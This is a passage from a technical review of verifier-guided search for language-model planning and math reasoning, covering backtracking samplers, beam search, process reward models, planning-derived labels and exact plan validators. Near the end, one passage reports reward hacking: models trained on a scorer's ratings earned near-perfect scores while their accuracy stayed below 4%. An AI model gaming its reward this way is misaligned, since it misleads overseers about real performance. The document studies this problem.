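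From any unfinished text, VGB gives every possible move a weight:

- Adding a letter has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that letter times the verifier's score for the longer text.
- Erasing the last letter has a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current text.

It then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It can only add a letter to an empty text and only erase one from a full-length text. The proofs cover a version of VGB that also stays where it is half the time. The figures below leave out those pauses, which don't change the balance between adding and erasing.

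In the late-score example, VGB adds zeros and ones equally often, as the one-way method does, but it erases the last letter 65% of the time if that letter is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one.

The three-letter example works in much the same way. When ε = 0.1, VGB adds an a slightly too often, but the inflated score of a text ending in a also makes VGB slightly more likely to erase that letter, 51.2% of the time compared with 48.8% for a b. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly. How often VGB visits a full-length text depends only on the generator's probability for that text and the text's final score, so errors in earlier scores don't affect it.

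The main theorem makes this precise. It requires the final score to be exact and every earlier score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB's output can then come as close to the target distribution as one likes, in a number of moves that grows roughly as

H² · (1 + ε)⁴

A run may stop on an unfinished text, and the theorem guarantees a full-length one only with a probability of about 1 in 8(1 + ε)H. Repeating the run until it produces a full-length text raises the total to about H³ moves, although a known modification would bring this back to H². A one-way method needs H moves. Ignoring constant factors, a text of 100 letters takes 100 moves with a one-way method and about a million with repeated runs that lack the modification.

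VGB still takes far less computation than drawing complete texts until one is acceptable. In the three-letter example, a random 50-letter text is acceptable about once in 640 million attempts, while 50³ is 125,000.

The condition on the earlier scores is strict. If a good step should score 0.5 but gets 0.001, the score is off by a factor of 500, and the fourth power of 500 is over 60 billion. A small absolute error isn't enough either. If only one text of 20 zeros and ones is correct, scores of zero throughout the first half are wrong by at most 0.001, but they don't help find the correct text.

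The need for an exact final score is an even larger obstacle for everyday plans, because no program can check them. The theory also assumes that the score estimates the chance of success, but PlaSma's validity score doesn't.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the exact final score is unavailable, provided that the scores, including the final one, meet a condition on their average error. VGB then gives most good texts at least a certain fraction of the probability they should have, but that fraction can be tiny. For a text of seven letters with accurate scores, the theorem guarantees at least 1/3,360 of the intended probability for all but a tenth of the target distribution, in a number of moves that grows as H⁵, where H is the length of the text. These are worst-case bounds, so VGB may do much better in practice, but they offer little assurance to someone who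 needs one reliable plan.

The experiments are small and suggest that the benefits are real but uneven. One uses strings of zeros and ones divided into blocks, where a wrong choice does not become obvious until the next digit. Small networks trained as verifiers learned to detect past mistakes long before they learned to predict them. Until then, a method that could not go back had to guess once per block, so its chance of getting through eight blocks was about 1 in 256. VGB, which could go back after a wrong guess, found a correct string in less time, and its advantage grew with string length.

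In a more realistic task, a language model with 500 million parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the intended distribution of test lengths better than the one-way method (an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, about two standard errors apart). It was no better on the types of object in the tests or on the number of different tests. VGB usually needed more computation, even though it stopped at the first full-length text in these experiments instead of running for as long as the theory requires.

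*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to continuous data such as images and finds a similar trade-off. Verifier errors don't change the target distribution, under stated assumptions, but they can make the method slower to reach it. On a small budget, the extra checks may not be worth running.

### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Most searches in use can't backtrack. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang compared such a search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently and prunes nothing. They measured the solve rate, the share of problems for which at least one generated answer is correct.

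The test problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on the training sets of these benchmarks. One verifier, an outcome value model, estimated the chance that a partial solution would end correctly. The other, a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, predicted whether each step was correct.

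At a sample size of 8, for example, the search kept 8 partial solutions, tried 8 next steps for each, and finished with 8 complete solutions. Repeated sampling wrote 8 solutions. The search therefore generated about eight times as much text, so the comparison favours the search.

With one sample, guided search was clearly better. On GSM8K, the search with the PRM started more than 20 points ahead of repeated sampling, but it had fallen behind by 16 samples and was about 5 points lower at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search with the outcome value model at 4 samples. The table shows how many percentage points guided search was ahead (+) or behind (−) on MATH, with DeepSeekMath as the generator.

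| Verifier | Samples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At 32 samples, the search generally fell further behind as the problems got harder, although people most want a search for hard problems. It also did worse on difficulty levels missing from the training data. The PRM's larger losses may be partly due to its labels, which Yu and colleagues found noisy and sometimes missing.

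The search still improved as it kept more solutions, but repeated sampling improved faster. Its 32 solutions start independently, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In a guided search, many of the kept solutions can share the same early step, and if that step is wrong, they all fail. Generating more candidates while still keeping only 8 didn't help and sometimes lowered the solve rate.

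To find out why searches failed, the researchers looked at runs that used the outcome value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates at every step. They counted a candidate as good if at least one of several attempts to finish it reached the right answer, using 4 attempts on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They attributed a failure to selection if the search dropped all the good candidates available at some step, and to the generator if it proposed no good candidate at some step. Selection accounted for between 77.1% and 88.6% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems.

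The true share may be somewhat lower because this test, like Math-Shepherd's hard rule, counts some flawed beginnings as good, and dropping one of those is hardly a serious mistake. But the shares are high enough that the verifier's choices were probably still the main problem. The failures were also most common at steps with few good candidates, which fits the arithmetic for a verifier choosing among mostly bad ones.

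A separate test isolated the first selection. As the number of candidates rose to as many as 256, more problems had at least one good candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one hardly improved, levelled off or even declined. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap between how often a good candidate was available and how often the verifier kept one, but the gap was still large when it kept 16.

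The solve rate favours repeated sampling because it assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the 32. That is reasonable for formal proofs, which a computer can check, and for some programs. But PlaSma gives its user one plan, and it has no way to pick out the single good one among 32. The single-answer results, where guided search did well in this study, are therefore more relevant to PlaSma.

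Even for a single answer, though, a search has to beat best-of-N, in which the verifier only chooses among complete solutions. Cinquin and colleagues compared the two on 23 sets of math problems, using a newer 7-billion-parameter generator and its matching PRM. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight complete solutions, PRM picks one by its final score | 72.7% |
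| Beam search, four kept, six next steps for each | 71.8–71.9% |
| One path kept, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% |
| One path kept, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% |
| Eight complete solutions, at least one correct | 79.8% |

Beam search was statistically indistinguishable from choosing among eight complete solutions, but it generated much more text. The two searches that kept a single path were significantly worse, and raising the number of next steps from 6 to 20 didn't help them. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until a higher PRM score no longer seems worth the extra sampling. It also did worse than choosing among complete solutions. The last row shows that the generator often found a correct answer that the PRM didn't choose, so better verification could have added up to seven points without any search.

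These results don't contradict the gains that Dalal and colleagues found for PRM-guided search, since their comparison was with no search. Using a PRM to guide a search can give better results than a single attempt, but no better than using the PRM to score finished attempts.

### Relying less on the ranking

Yu and colleagues tried two simple ways to keep the verifier from dropping every good candidate. The first draws the survivors at random, favouring higher scores, as Xie and colleagues did. The second has the generator finish each candidate once, then averages the verifier's scores for the unfinished and finished solutions. They measured how often at least one good candidate survived. The table shows the change from ordinary ranking, in percentage points, with 8 of 64 candidates kept.

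| Change to the selection | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 |
| Finished solution counts for half of the score | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Finished solution counts for three quarters | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Finished solution counts for all of it | +1.8 | +1.7 |

A higher temperature makes the scores matter less. At a temperature of 10, they should hardly matter, because if scores lie between 0 and 1, the best possible candidate is only about 10% more likely to be drawn first than the worst. So on MATH, choosing almost at random kept a good path more often than following the verifier did. On difficulty levels missing from the training data, random choice gained as much as 11.8 points.

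The verifier's scores may still be useful. The measure is whether at least one of the eight paths kept is good, which favors varied selections, and random selections are varied. The eight highest-scoring paths may include more good ones on average, but they tend to be all good or all bad together. The measure also covers only single selections, and a nearly random choice repeated at every step would lose most of the benefit of pruning. Yu and colleagues didn't report how many more problems either change would solve.

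The results for finished solutions suggest that the verifier judges complete work better than partial work, since the best results on MATH came from leaving out the score for the partial solution. This agrees with the correlations Cinquin and colleagues measured. However, choosing this way takes a lot of computation, because the generator has to finish all 64 candidates at every step.

Joo and Klabjan aim for variety more directly. Their search chooses a set of candidates with high scores but subtracts a penalty that grows as the candidates become more alike, as measured by the PRM's internal representations of them. The penalty is 5B for five identical candidates and √5 · B, or about 2.2B, for five completely unrelated ones, where B reflects how unreliable the scores seem to be. If similar candidates have similar errors, this penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain.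 It therefore addresses the case of ten near-copies filling the whole beam.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators and a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters, at budgets of 16 and 64 partial solutions. Compared with ordinary PRM-guided search, it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.4 points on a set of 500 MATH problems and changed it by −0.2 to +1.8 points on GSM8K. They report average gains of 17 to 35%, but these are relative gains, heavily influenced by contests with only 30 problems each. In one such contest, a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as a gain of 88%. The improvement on the larger sets was smaller, but it took almost no extra computation (0.27% more running time at the smaller budget) and no new training.

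Another option is to run several guided attempts independently and combine their answers, so that one bad selection can't spoil all of them. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. On samples of 100 problems from three benchmarks, it was among the best methods at nearly every budget. Ordinary beam search did about as well on MATH, but it lost more accuracy than the combined method, especially on science questions, when the researchers deliberately corrupted the verifier's scores.

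## How far the verifier's judgement carries beyond its training data

A verifier that does well on held-out steps may do much worse on a different kind of plan. Brahman and colleagues trained PlaSma's verifier on about 3,000 everyday plans, then trained it again on household examples before using it in the VirtualHome simulator, so their results don't show how well the original verifier would have done there. New plans can follow different rules, run longer, or reach a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way. How reliable the verifier's scores are on such plans depends on which features of the text it has learned to use.

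### Consistent steps and the wrong goal

In mathematics, reward models seem to respond more to whether a solution is coherent than to whether it answers the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the problem statement hardly changed the scores, while altering the numbers in a solution or disrupting the flow of its reasoning changed them considerably. A coherent solution to the wrong problem might therefore get a good score.

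PlaSma's verifier could also make too little use of the goal. In its training data, each goal comes with both valid and invalid steps from the same plan, so the goal alone can't distinguish them. Many of the invalid steps are recognisable without it, since fetching the toothbrush twice in a row is a mistake whatever the person wants to do. A verifier that made little use of the goal could still do fairly well on such examples. It would even catch repeated steps in plans on new subjects, but it wouldn't detect that a sensible plan was for a different goal. One could test this by scoring a plan's steps under a different goal and measuring how far the scores fall.

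### Step labels from a planner

Formal planning problems, where a program can work out the right label for every step, can broaden a verifier's training. A formal domain lists the facts that can be true, the actions, and each action's preconditions and effects. For example, in the Ferry domain, a car can board only if the ferry is empty and at the car's location. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to the goal.

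Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used eleven such domains to make 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems. Their procedure works like this:

1. From the current state, it draws several random actions, including some that are impossible there.
2. It labels each action with the help of a planner that always finds a best plan if there is one.
3. It turns each action into an English sentence with a fixed template and stores the sentence with its label.
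4. It carries out the first action of a best plan and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the goal.

There are five labels. The examples in the table are invented, but they follow the rules of Sokoban, one of the domains. In Sokoban, a robot pushes boxes to marked places and can't pull them back.

| Label | Kind of step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-executable: a precondition isn't met | Push a box from across the room |
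| 0.25 | Dead end: the goal is now out of reach | Push a box into the wrong corner |
| 0.5 | Backtracking: the best plan from here returns to an earlier state | Walk away from the box, then have to walk back |
| 0.75 | Suboptimal: the step works but belongs to no best plan | Set off on a longer route around the box |
| 1 | Optimal: the step belongs to at least one best plan | Push the box along the shortest route |

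When the domain's rules are known, these labels avoid both the disagreements of human labelling and the luck of sampled continuations. They also combine into one score whether a step is possible, whether it leaves the goal within reach, and whether it wastes effort, which other labels keep separate. The choice of scores is open to debate. One could argue that a dead end should score lowest, because an impossible action often just fails, while no later step can reach the goal after a dead end.

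The procedure always continues with an optimal action, so each bad step follows only correct ones, as is mostly the case with PlaSma's pseudo-negatives. The verifier therefore learns little from these steps about plans that have already gone wrong.

### From mathematics to planning

Pisano and Navigli trained verifiers on a mixture of planning steps and one of two mathematical datasets, PRM800K (labels from people) or Math-Shepherd (labels from continuations). They also further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest public mathematics verifier of its size, on planning steps. They kept one domain, Rooms, out of the training data. In Rooms, an agent must turn off all the lights in a set of connected rooms, and each door breaks once the agent has gone through it. Leaving a room too early can therefore make the goal unreachable.

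For each plan in the test, the verifier had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. Unlike the F1 score for PlaSma's verifier, the F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty plans in which the verifier located the first error and the share of correct plans in which it accepted every step. The table shows the verifiers' results before and after training on planning data.

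| Verifier | Familiar domains: errors located | Familiar domains: correct plans accepted | Familiar domains: F1 | Rooms: errors located | Rooms: correct plans accepted | Rooms: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5% → 99.1% | 68.2% → 86.0% | 44.0 → 92.1 | 9.5% → 83.1% | 100% → 98.9% | 17.3 → 90.3 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | 39.7% → 99.2% | 87.5% → 83.7% | 54.6 → 90.8 | 14.8% → 75.4% | 100% → 86.8% | 25.7 → 80.7 |
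| Llama, PRM800K | 49.4% → 99.2% | 51.1% → 90.1% | 50.2 → 94.5 | 46.9% → 75.7% | 99.5% → 82.9% | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 14.9% → 96.8% | 1.6% → 83.0% | 2.9 → 89.3 | 14.7% → 81.3% | 0% → 99.9% | 0.0 → 89.6 |

Before the new training, the strong mathematics verifier accepted every correct plan in Rooms but located fewer than one error in ten. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd accepted none of the correct plans. Good results in mathematics evidently don't show whether a verifier will be too lenient or too strict elsewhere. The test may slightly overstate how poorly the verifiers carry over, because it relies on a cut-off between good and bad scores that a search wouldn't need if it only ranked candidates.

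The improvement in Rooms is encouraging because the verifiers had never seen its rules. They had also seen few dead ends, since most of the training domains remain solvable from almost any state. Checking steps may carry over to new domains better than writing plans does. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator that wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in its ten training domains but for none of the problems in two unseen domains. The comparison is loose because the models and test domains differ.

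However, the training and test plans share the same template wording. The Rooms result shows that a verifier can apply what it has learned to new rules, but not that it can do so when steps are phrased differently. Unlike the training and test plans, everyday plans have no template wording, and steps such as "Grab toothbrush" come without a list of preconditions.

### Smaller gains on ordinary reasoning

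Natural text is a harder test of transfer. The next table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench, which contains mathematical solutions, and on the biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic parts of another benchmark, MR-Ben.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | MR-Ben without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
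| Llama, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but this is a relative figure and comes mostly from the weakest verifier. The other three gained at most 2.4 points. The mixed training sets were also about twice as large as the purely mathematical ones, and no control added the same amount of mathematics instead, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the planning data. The gains outside mathematics are larger and harder to explain by the amount of training data alone.

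Some of the improvement comes from the verifier becoming stricter. In biology, the strong verifier located 18.4% of errors after the new training, up from 13.2%, but it accepted only 75.7% of the correct solutions, down from 86.1%. The same trade-off appeared in all six subjects of MR-Ben, including mathematics. F1 can still rise because it is the harmonic mean of these two rates, which depends mostly on the smaller one. A search might not benefit, especially if the generator produces few good steps and the verifier now rejects more of them.

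Planning data can't replace natural reasoning data for training a verifier. A verifier trained on planning steps alone reached an F1 of 84.0 in Rooms but 18.4 on ProcessBench, where the same model trained on PRM800K reached 60.6.

Training on planning data may help a verifier detect when a solution to another kind of problem is set up wrongly. Verifiers trained with planning data were better at this in the 100 examples that Pisano and Navigli read. One solution to a counting problem assumed that the items had to stay in three fixed groups, which excluded many valid arrangements. After that assumption, the verifier trained without planning data still gave fairly high scores, while the other's scores dropped sharply. Pisano and Navigli suggest that training on explicit preconditions makes a verifier more sensitive to broken constraints. That would be useful for everyday plans, but 100 examples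 are too few to establish the effect.

### Longer plans

Pisano and Navigli left out problems with very long plans, mainly because verifiers have trouble learning from them. The best plans in their data average about eight steps. Whether a verifier trained on short plans can judge long ones depends partly on the rules of the domain, according to a theoretical paper by Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. The paper is about checking whole plans, but a step verifier faces much of the same task because it has to know which facts hold after the plan so far.

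Suppose a plan adds coloured balls to a bag, and the action "remove red" takes out all the red balls. If the rules forbid adding red when the bag already contains it and removing red when it doesn't, the two actions must alternate. The verifier can then tell whether the bag contains red by counting the additions of red, adding one if red was there at the start, and subtracting the removals. Transformers can learn to count in a way that still works on texts longer than those they were trained on.

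If the rules allow any action at any time, the verifier can't tell what is in the bag by counting additions and removals. "Add red, add red, remove red" has two additions and one removal, but leaves no red in the bag. The verifier has to rely only on the last action that affected red, and transformers tend not to learn to do this for texts longer than those they were trained on. Actions whose effects depend on the current state can cause similar trouble. If pressing a button toggles a light, the verifier needs to know whether the number of presses is odd or even.

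Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check plans longer than those in their training data if no action undoes a fact, or if every effect of an action always changes something. This holds even when the longer plans contain more objects. Without these restrictions, they show that there are domains where transformers should not be expected to learn this. Their experiments agreed with the theory. The positive result assumes an idealised form of training, and the proofs cover models that read from left to right, unlike PlaSma's RoBERTa verifier.

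Everyday plans are probably among the harder ones to check. A person can wash hands that are already clean, and can turn the oven off, on and off again. PlaSma treats every repetition as invalid, which may make checking easier by bringing the plans closer to the case where each step changes something. Its training plans are short, so they offer little evidence about how it would judge the twentieth step of a plan.

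### Valid steps that look unusual

A plan can also be unfamiliar just because its steps come in a different order. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) studied this problem with equations of the form ax + b = cx + d, for which a program can determine exactly which steps are valid. The judges were three general language models with up to about 20 billion parameters, rather than trained step verifiers, and they saw each solution in full.

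For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the standard solution goes to 2x + 7 = −5, then 2x = −12, then x = −6. An unusual one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then goes to 4x = −24 and x = −6. Other unusual solutions added a term to both sides, moved terms to the right, divided by a constant, multiplied by an expression containing x, or squared both sides. The last two steps can introduce false answers, so solutions that used them also checked every answer in the original equation.

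The judges accepted between 92% and 98% of the valid standard solutions but rejected between 76% and 85% of the valid unusual ones. The two riskier kinds of detour can't alone explain the high rejection rate. If each of the six kinds made up a sixth of the unusual solutions, the judges must have rejected at least 63% of the other four kinds, even if they rejected every solution of the riskier two.

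Mazdarani and Toxtli then tried two kinds of further training, one on 27,000 labelled solutions and one on 4,000 for which another language model had written better explanations. The flawed solutions in the table are unusual ones that contain a real error.

| Judge | Training | Valid standard solutions accepted | Valid unusual solutions accepted | Flawed unusual solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
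| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 98.3% | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Labelled solutions | 75.0% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Better explanations | 98.1% | 94.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 93.9% | 16.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Labelled solutions | 49.2% | 57.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Better explanations | 86.7% | 85.6% | 20.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 92.2% | 14.7% | 87.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Labelled solutions | 99.7% | 97.5% | 42.8% |
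| Phi-4-Reasoning | Better explanations | 98.6% | 93.6% | 98.3% |

Without further training, GPT-OSS rejected 76% of the valid unusual solutions and 72% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. It seems to have treated the unfamiliar step itself as the error. The unusual route even affected the simpler task of judging the final answer, which can be checked by putting it into the equation. Phi-4-Reasoning recognised the correct final answer in 92% of the valid standard solutions but in only 56% of the valid unusual ones.

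Further training worked well only for Phi-4-Reasoning with the better explanations. In several other cases, the judge became more likely to accept everything, including the errors. The tests used the same six kinds of detour as the training, so even the good result doesn't show that the judge would accept a new kind. Each result also comes from a single run.

Asking an untrained judge several times and taking the majority vote sometimes lowered its accuracy. GPT-OSS judged 54% of the unusual solutions correctly with one answer, but only 31% with a vote over seven. It made the same mistake most of the time, so the vote usually confirmed the mistake. Voting did help Qwen3-14B after it was trained on labelled solutions, raising the share of unusual solutions it judged correctly from 78% to 85%.

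Everyday plans give a verifier many chances to mistake an unusual plan for a bad one. Brahman and colleagues note that a goal may have many equally valid plans, yet PlaSma's training data label some harmless changes of order as invalid. A verifier's bias toward the usual order does harm mainly when circumstances rule that order out, because otherwise the search still finds a good plan. In one PlaSma test case, the goal is to empty a dryer's lint filter when the lint trap is too hot to touch, and a good plan has the person put on a heat-resistant glove. Few ordinary plans for this chore would mention a glove, so a verifier that gives unfamiliar steps low scores might rate this step below one that burns the person's hand.

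Rewording a plan's steps and swapping the order of independent ones would be an easy way to test whether the verifier is responding to the plan's form. If it isn't, the scores should stay about the same.

### Training against a model that writes errors

The corruptions in PlaSma's training data never change, so the verifier can learn to recognise them and still miss other mistakes. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead trained a second model to rewrite correct steps from mathematical solutions so that they are wrong but still look right. The verifier learns to reject the rewritten steps.

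The verifier earns +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each incorrect one. The error-writing model earns +1 if its wrong step passes as correct, 0 if the verifier catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The models take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the verifier's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from both current and earlier versions of the error-writing model, so that the verifier keeps catching the easier mistakes. Juneja and colleagues add terms that discourage either model from changing too abruptly or always giving the same output. Under certain assumptions, this kind of training settles into an equilibrium where neither model can increase its reward by changing alone, but they don't claim that their training reached it.

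The error-writing model's errors became subtler during training. One problem involves a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The question is how likely the second roll is to be a 2. Early in training, the model miscounted the odd faces. Later it doubled all the faces instead of only the odd ones. Later still, it worked out the two possible dice correctly, with chances of 2/6 and 1/6, but then took the plain average, 1/4. The right answer weights them by the chances of an odd and an even first roll, which gives 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

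Juneja and colleagues used the verifier to guide four language models on five mathematical benchmarks and report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier verifier they tested. Averaging their results for each benchmark with equal weight gives a smaller gain, about 2.3 points:

| Benchmark | Average gain over the best earlier verifier |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |
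| AIME25 | +2.6 |
| AMC | +1.6 |

The new verifier did slightly worse than the earlier one on MATH500, the only benchmark that resembles the problems it was trained on. It did better on the other four, as one would hope if a verifier learns something general from varied errors. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 5.3 points on JEEBench, but the detailed results show a gain of about that size on OlympiadBench instead. On university-level science problems, the new verifier beat the earlier one by 1.2 to 1.7 points, but with the smallest of the four language models, a search without a trained verifier did better than both.

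To determine automatically whether a rewritten step is wrong, Juneja and colleagues compare it with the original step from a reference solution. They check whether the two are algebraically equivalent, whether the numbers and units agree, and whether the new step uses an illegal operation. This may mislabel a valid step that takes another route. For example, doubling 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 is valid, but the result isn't the same expression as the reference step 2x + 7 = −5. If many valid steps were mislabelled this way, training would reinforce the bias against unusual steps.

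The verifier also continued to accept steps that applied a theorem without meeting its preconditions. In one example, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that begins with three negative terms followed by five positive ones. Juneja and colleagues comment that the series converges only conditionally, but it doesn't converge at all, because each run of terms with the same sign adds or subtracts about 2, so the total keeps swinging back and forth. They suspect that their error-writing model rarely produced mistakes of this type, so the verifier had few examples to learn from.

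Missing preconditions are among the most important errors in plans, so formal domains are a natural place to try the same contest between an error-writing model and a verifier. A planner could label the error-writing model's output and would correctly mark valid detours as valid. For errands and chores, researchers would have to trust another model's labels or pay people to check them.

A verifier can also supply rewards for training a language model. Juneja and colleagues used theirs to raise a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when they rewarded only the final answer. They still rewarded correct final answers alongside good steps, which limited how much the model could gain from high verifier scores alone. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to maximise a scorer's ratings earned nearly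 perfect scores while their accuracy stayed below 4%. PlaSma avoids the strongest form of this problem because it doesn't train its generator on the verifier's scores. Its search does favour steps that the verifier overrates, but only among those the generator would have proposed anyway.

### Written steps and their effects

All of these verifiers judge text. Even the planner's labels assume that each action has exactly the effects its domain lists, so a verifier trained on them sees no examples of actions that fail when carried out. In an everyday plan, a verifier likewise treats "Preheat the oven" as evidence that the oven will be hot. It gives "Put the cake in the oven" the same high score even if the oven is broken, because the text of the plan so far is the same.

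Brahman and colleagues suggest that a robot or simulated agent could use, in place of the verifier, a module that judges whether an action is possible or safe in its surroundings. PlaSma's verifier has no input for what happened after a step. Someone could add "the oven is still cold" to the text, but the verifier was trained on plans in which nothing went wrong, so it may not use the information correctly.

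## Exact validators, whole-plan checks and action scoring for agents

PlaSma's verifier evaluates a step by its resemblance to human-written plans, without a list of the task's rules or access to the rest of the plan. Other checks have this information or estimate what an action will lead to.

| Check | What goes in | What an acceptance means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned step verifier | Goal, plan so far, one candidate step | The step resembles a good next step in the training data | Training examples, and a short model call for every candidate |
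| Exact validator | Formal rules, current state, one action | The action is possible under those rules | Someone has to write the rules |
| Learned whole-plan check | The request and a finished plan | The plan resembles a correct one | The generator has to finish the plan first |
| Action scorer for an agent | The task, what has happened so far, one possible action | The agent is likely to succeed after this action | Many recorded or simulated runs |

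### Checking actions against formal rules

An exact validator needs the same kind of formal description as a planner, usually written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Suppose a robot hand is holding a red block, and a blue block is on the table with nothing on top of it. The action "stack red on blue" has two preconditions: the hand holds the red block, and the blue block is clear. Both are true, so the validator accepts the action and updates the facts. The red block is now on the blue one, the hand is empty, and the blue block is no longer clear. If the generator then proposes "stack green on blue", the validator rejects it because both preconditions are false.

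VAL, a program for checking PDDL plans, works through a whole plan in this way and then tests whether the final state meets the goal. If the plan fails, VAL can report why. Belcamino and colleagues used these reports to set rewards when training their small generator further: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that runs but misses the goal, and −0.1 for an unmet precondition. The generator stopped improving after about half as many passes through the data as in ordinary training, but it still solved no problems in unfamiliar domains. VAL itself can check plans in unfamiliar domains because it applies the rules in each domain's description and doesn't rely on training.

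*VOLTS* (Massad, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model generates the plan. The model is a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a vocabulary in which each token stands for a complete action, such as "stack red on blue", so checking a token checks a whole step. A small program tests each candidate token against the current state and allows only possible actions into the plan. When several possible actions look promising, VOLTS follows them in parallel branches.

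On 2,000 problems from four standard planning domains, VOLTS returned valid plans for 76%. Its valid plans were on average 8% longer than those of Fast Downward, a classical planner that uses no language model. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, wrote valid plans for 7% of the problems, and a fine-tuned model without checks during generation did so for 0.13%.

The gap between 0.13% and 76% probably exaggerates what such checks usually contribute. The generator that Belcamino and colleagues trained has about a fifth as many parameters and no checks during generation, yet most of its plans for new problems in familiar domains were valid. The problems differ, but this shows that a fine-tuned model can do better than the one in this comparison. Some of the improvement may also come from the parallel branches.

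An accepted action is always possible under the rules, but it may not be useful. A robot could pick up the red block, put it down and pick it up again forever, and every action would pass. PlaSma showed the same gap between executable and correct plans in VirtualHome. *SEM-CTRL* (2025) addresses it by letting the model end the plan only once the goal holds. It combines this rule with a grammar for well-formed actions and rules such as "the hand must be empty before it picks something up", and uses a tree search to look for a plan that reaches the goal.

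The guarantee also depends on the formal description. If the description omits weight, a validator will accept stacking a heavy block on a fragile one. Everyday tasks usually have no formal description. To write one for brushing teeth, someone would have to list the facts that matter, including whether the cap is on the tube, and every action that changes them. Where a good description exists, a classical planner can often find the plan by itself, so the language model needs some other advantage, such as speed on a small device.

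### Language models that check their own plans

Using a language model as the validator avoids the need to write formal rules. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4. The model proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate request. If it found a fault, its criticism went into the next prompt with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The paper also tested replacing the GPT-4 judge with an exact checker, which was VAL for the planning problems.

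The tasks were a number puzzle (combine four numbers to make 24), colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, and block-stacking under two sets of names. "Mystery" block-stacking has the same rules as the ordinary version, but its terms have no meaning in the task, such as "succumb" for an action and "pain" for a precondition. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved.

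| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Exact checker, reports only "wrong" | Exact checker, names the first error | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Block-stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery block-stacking | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

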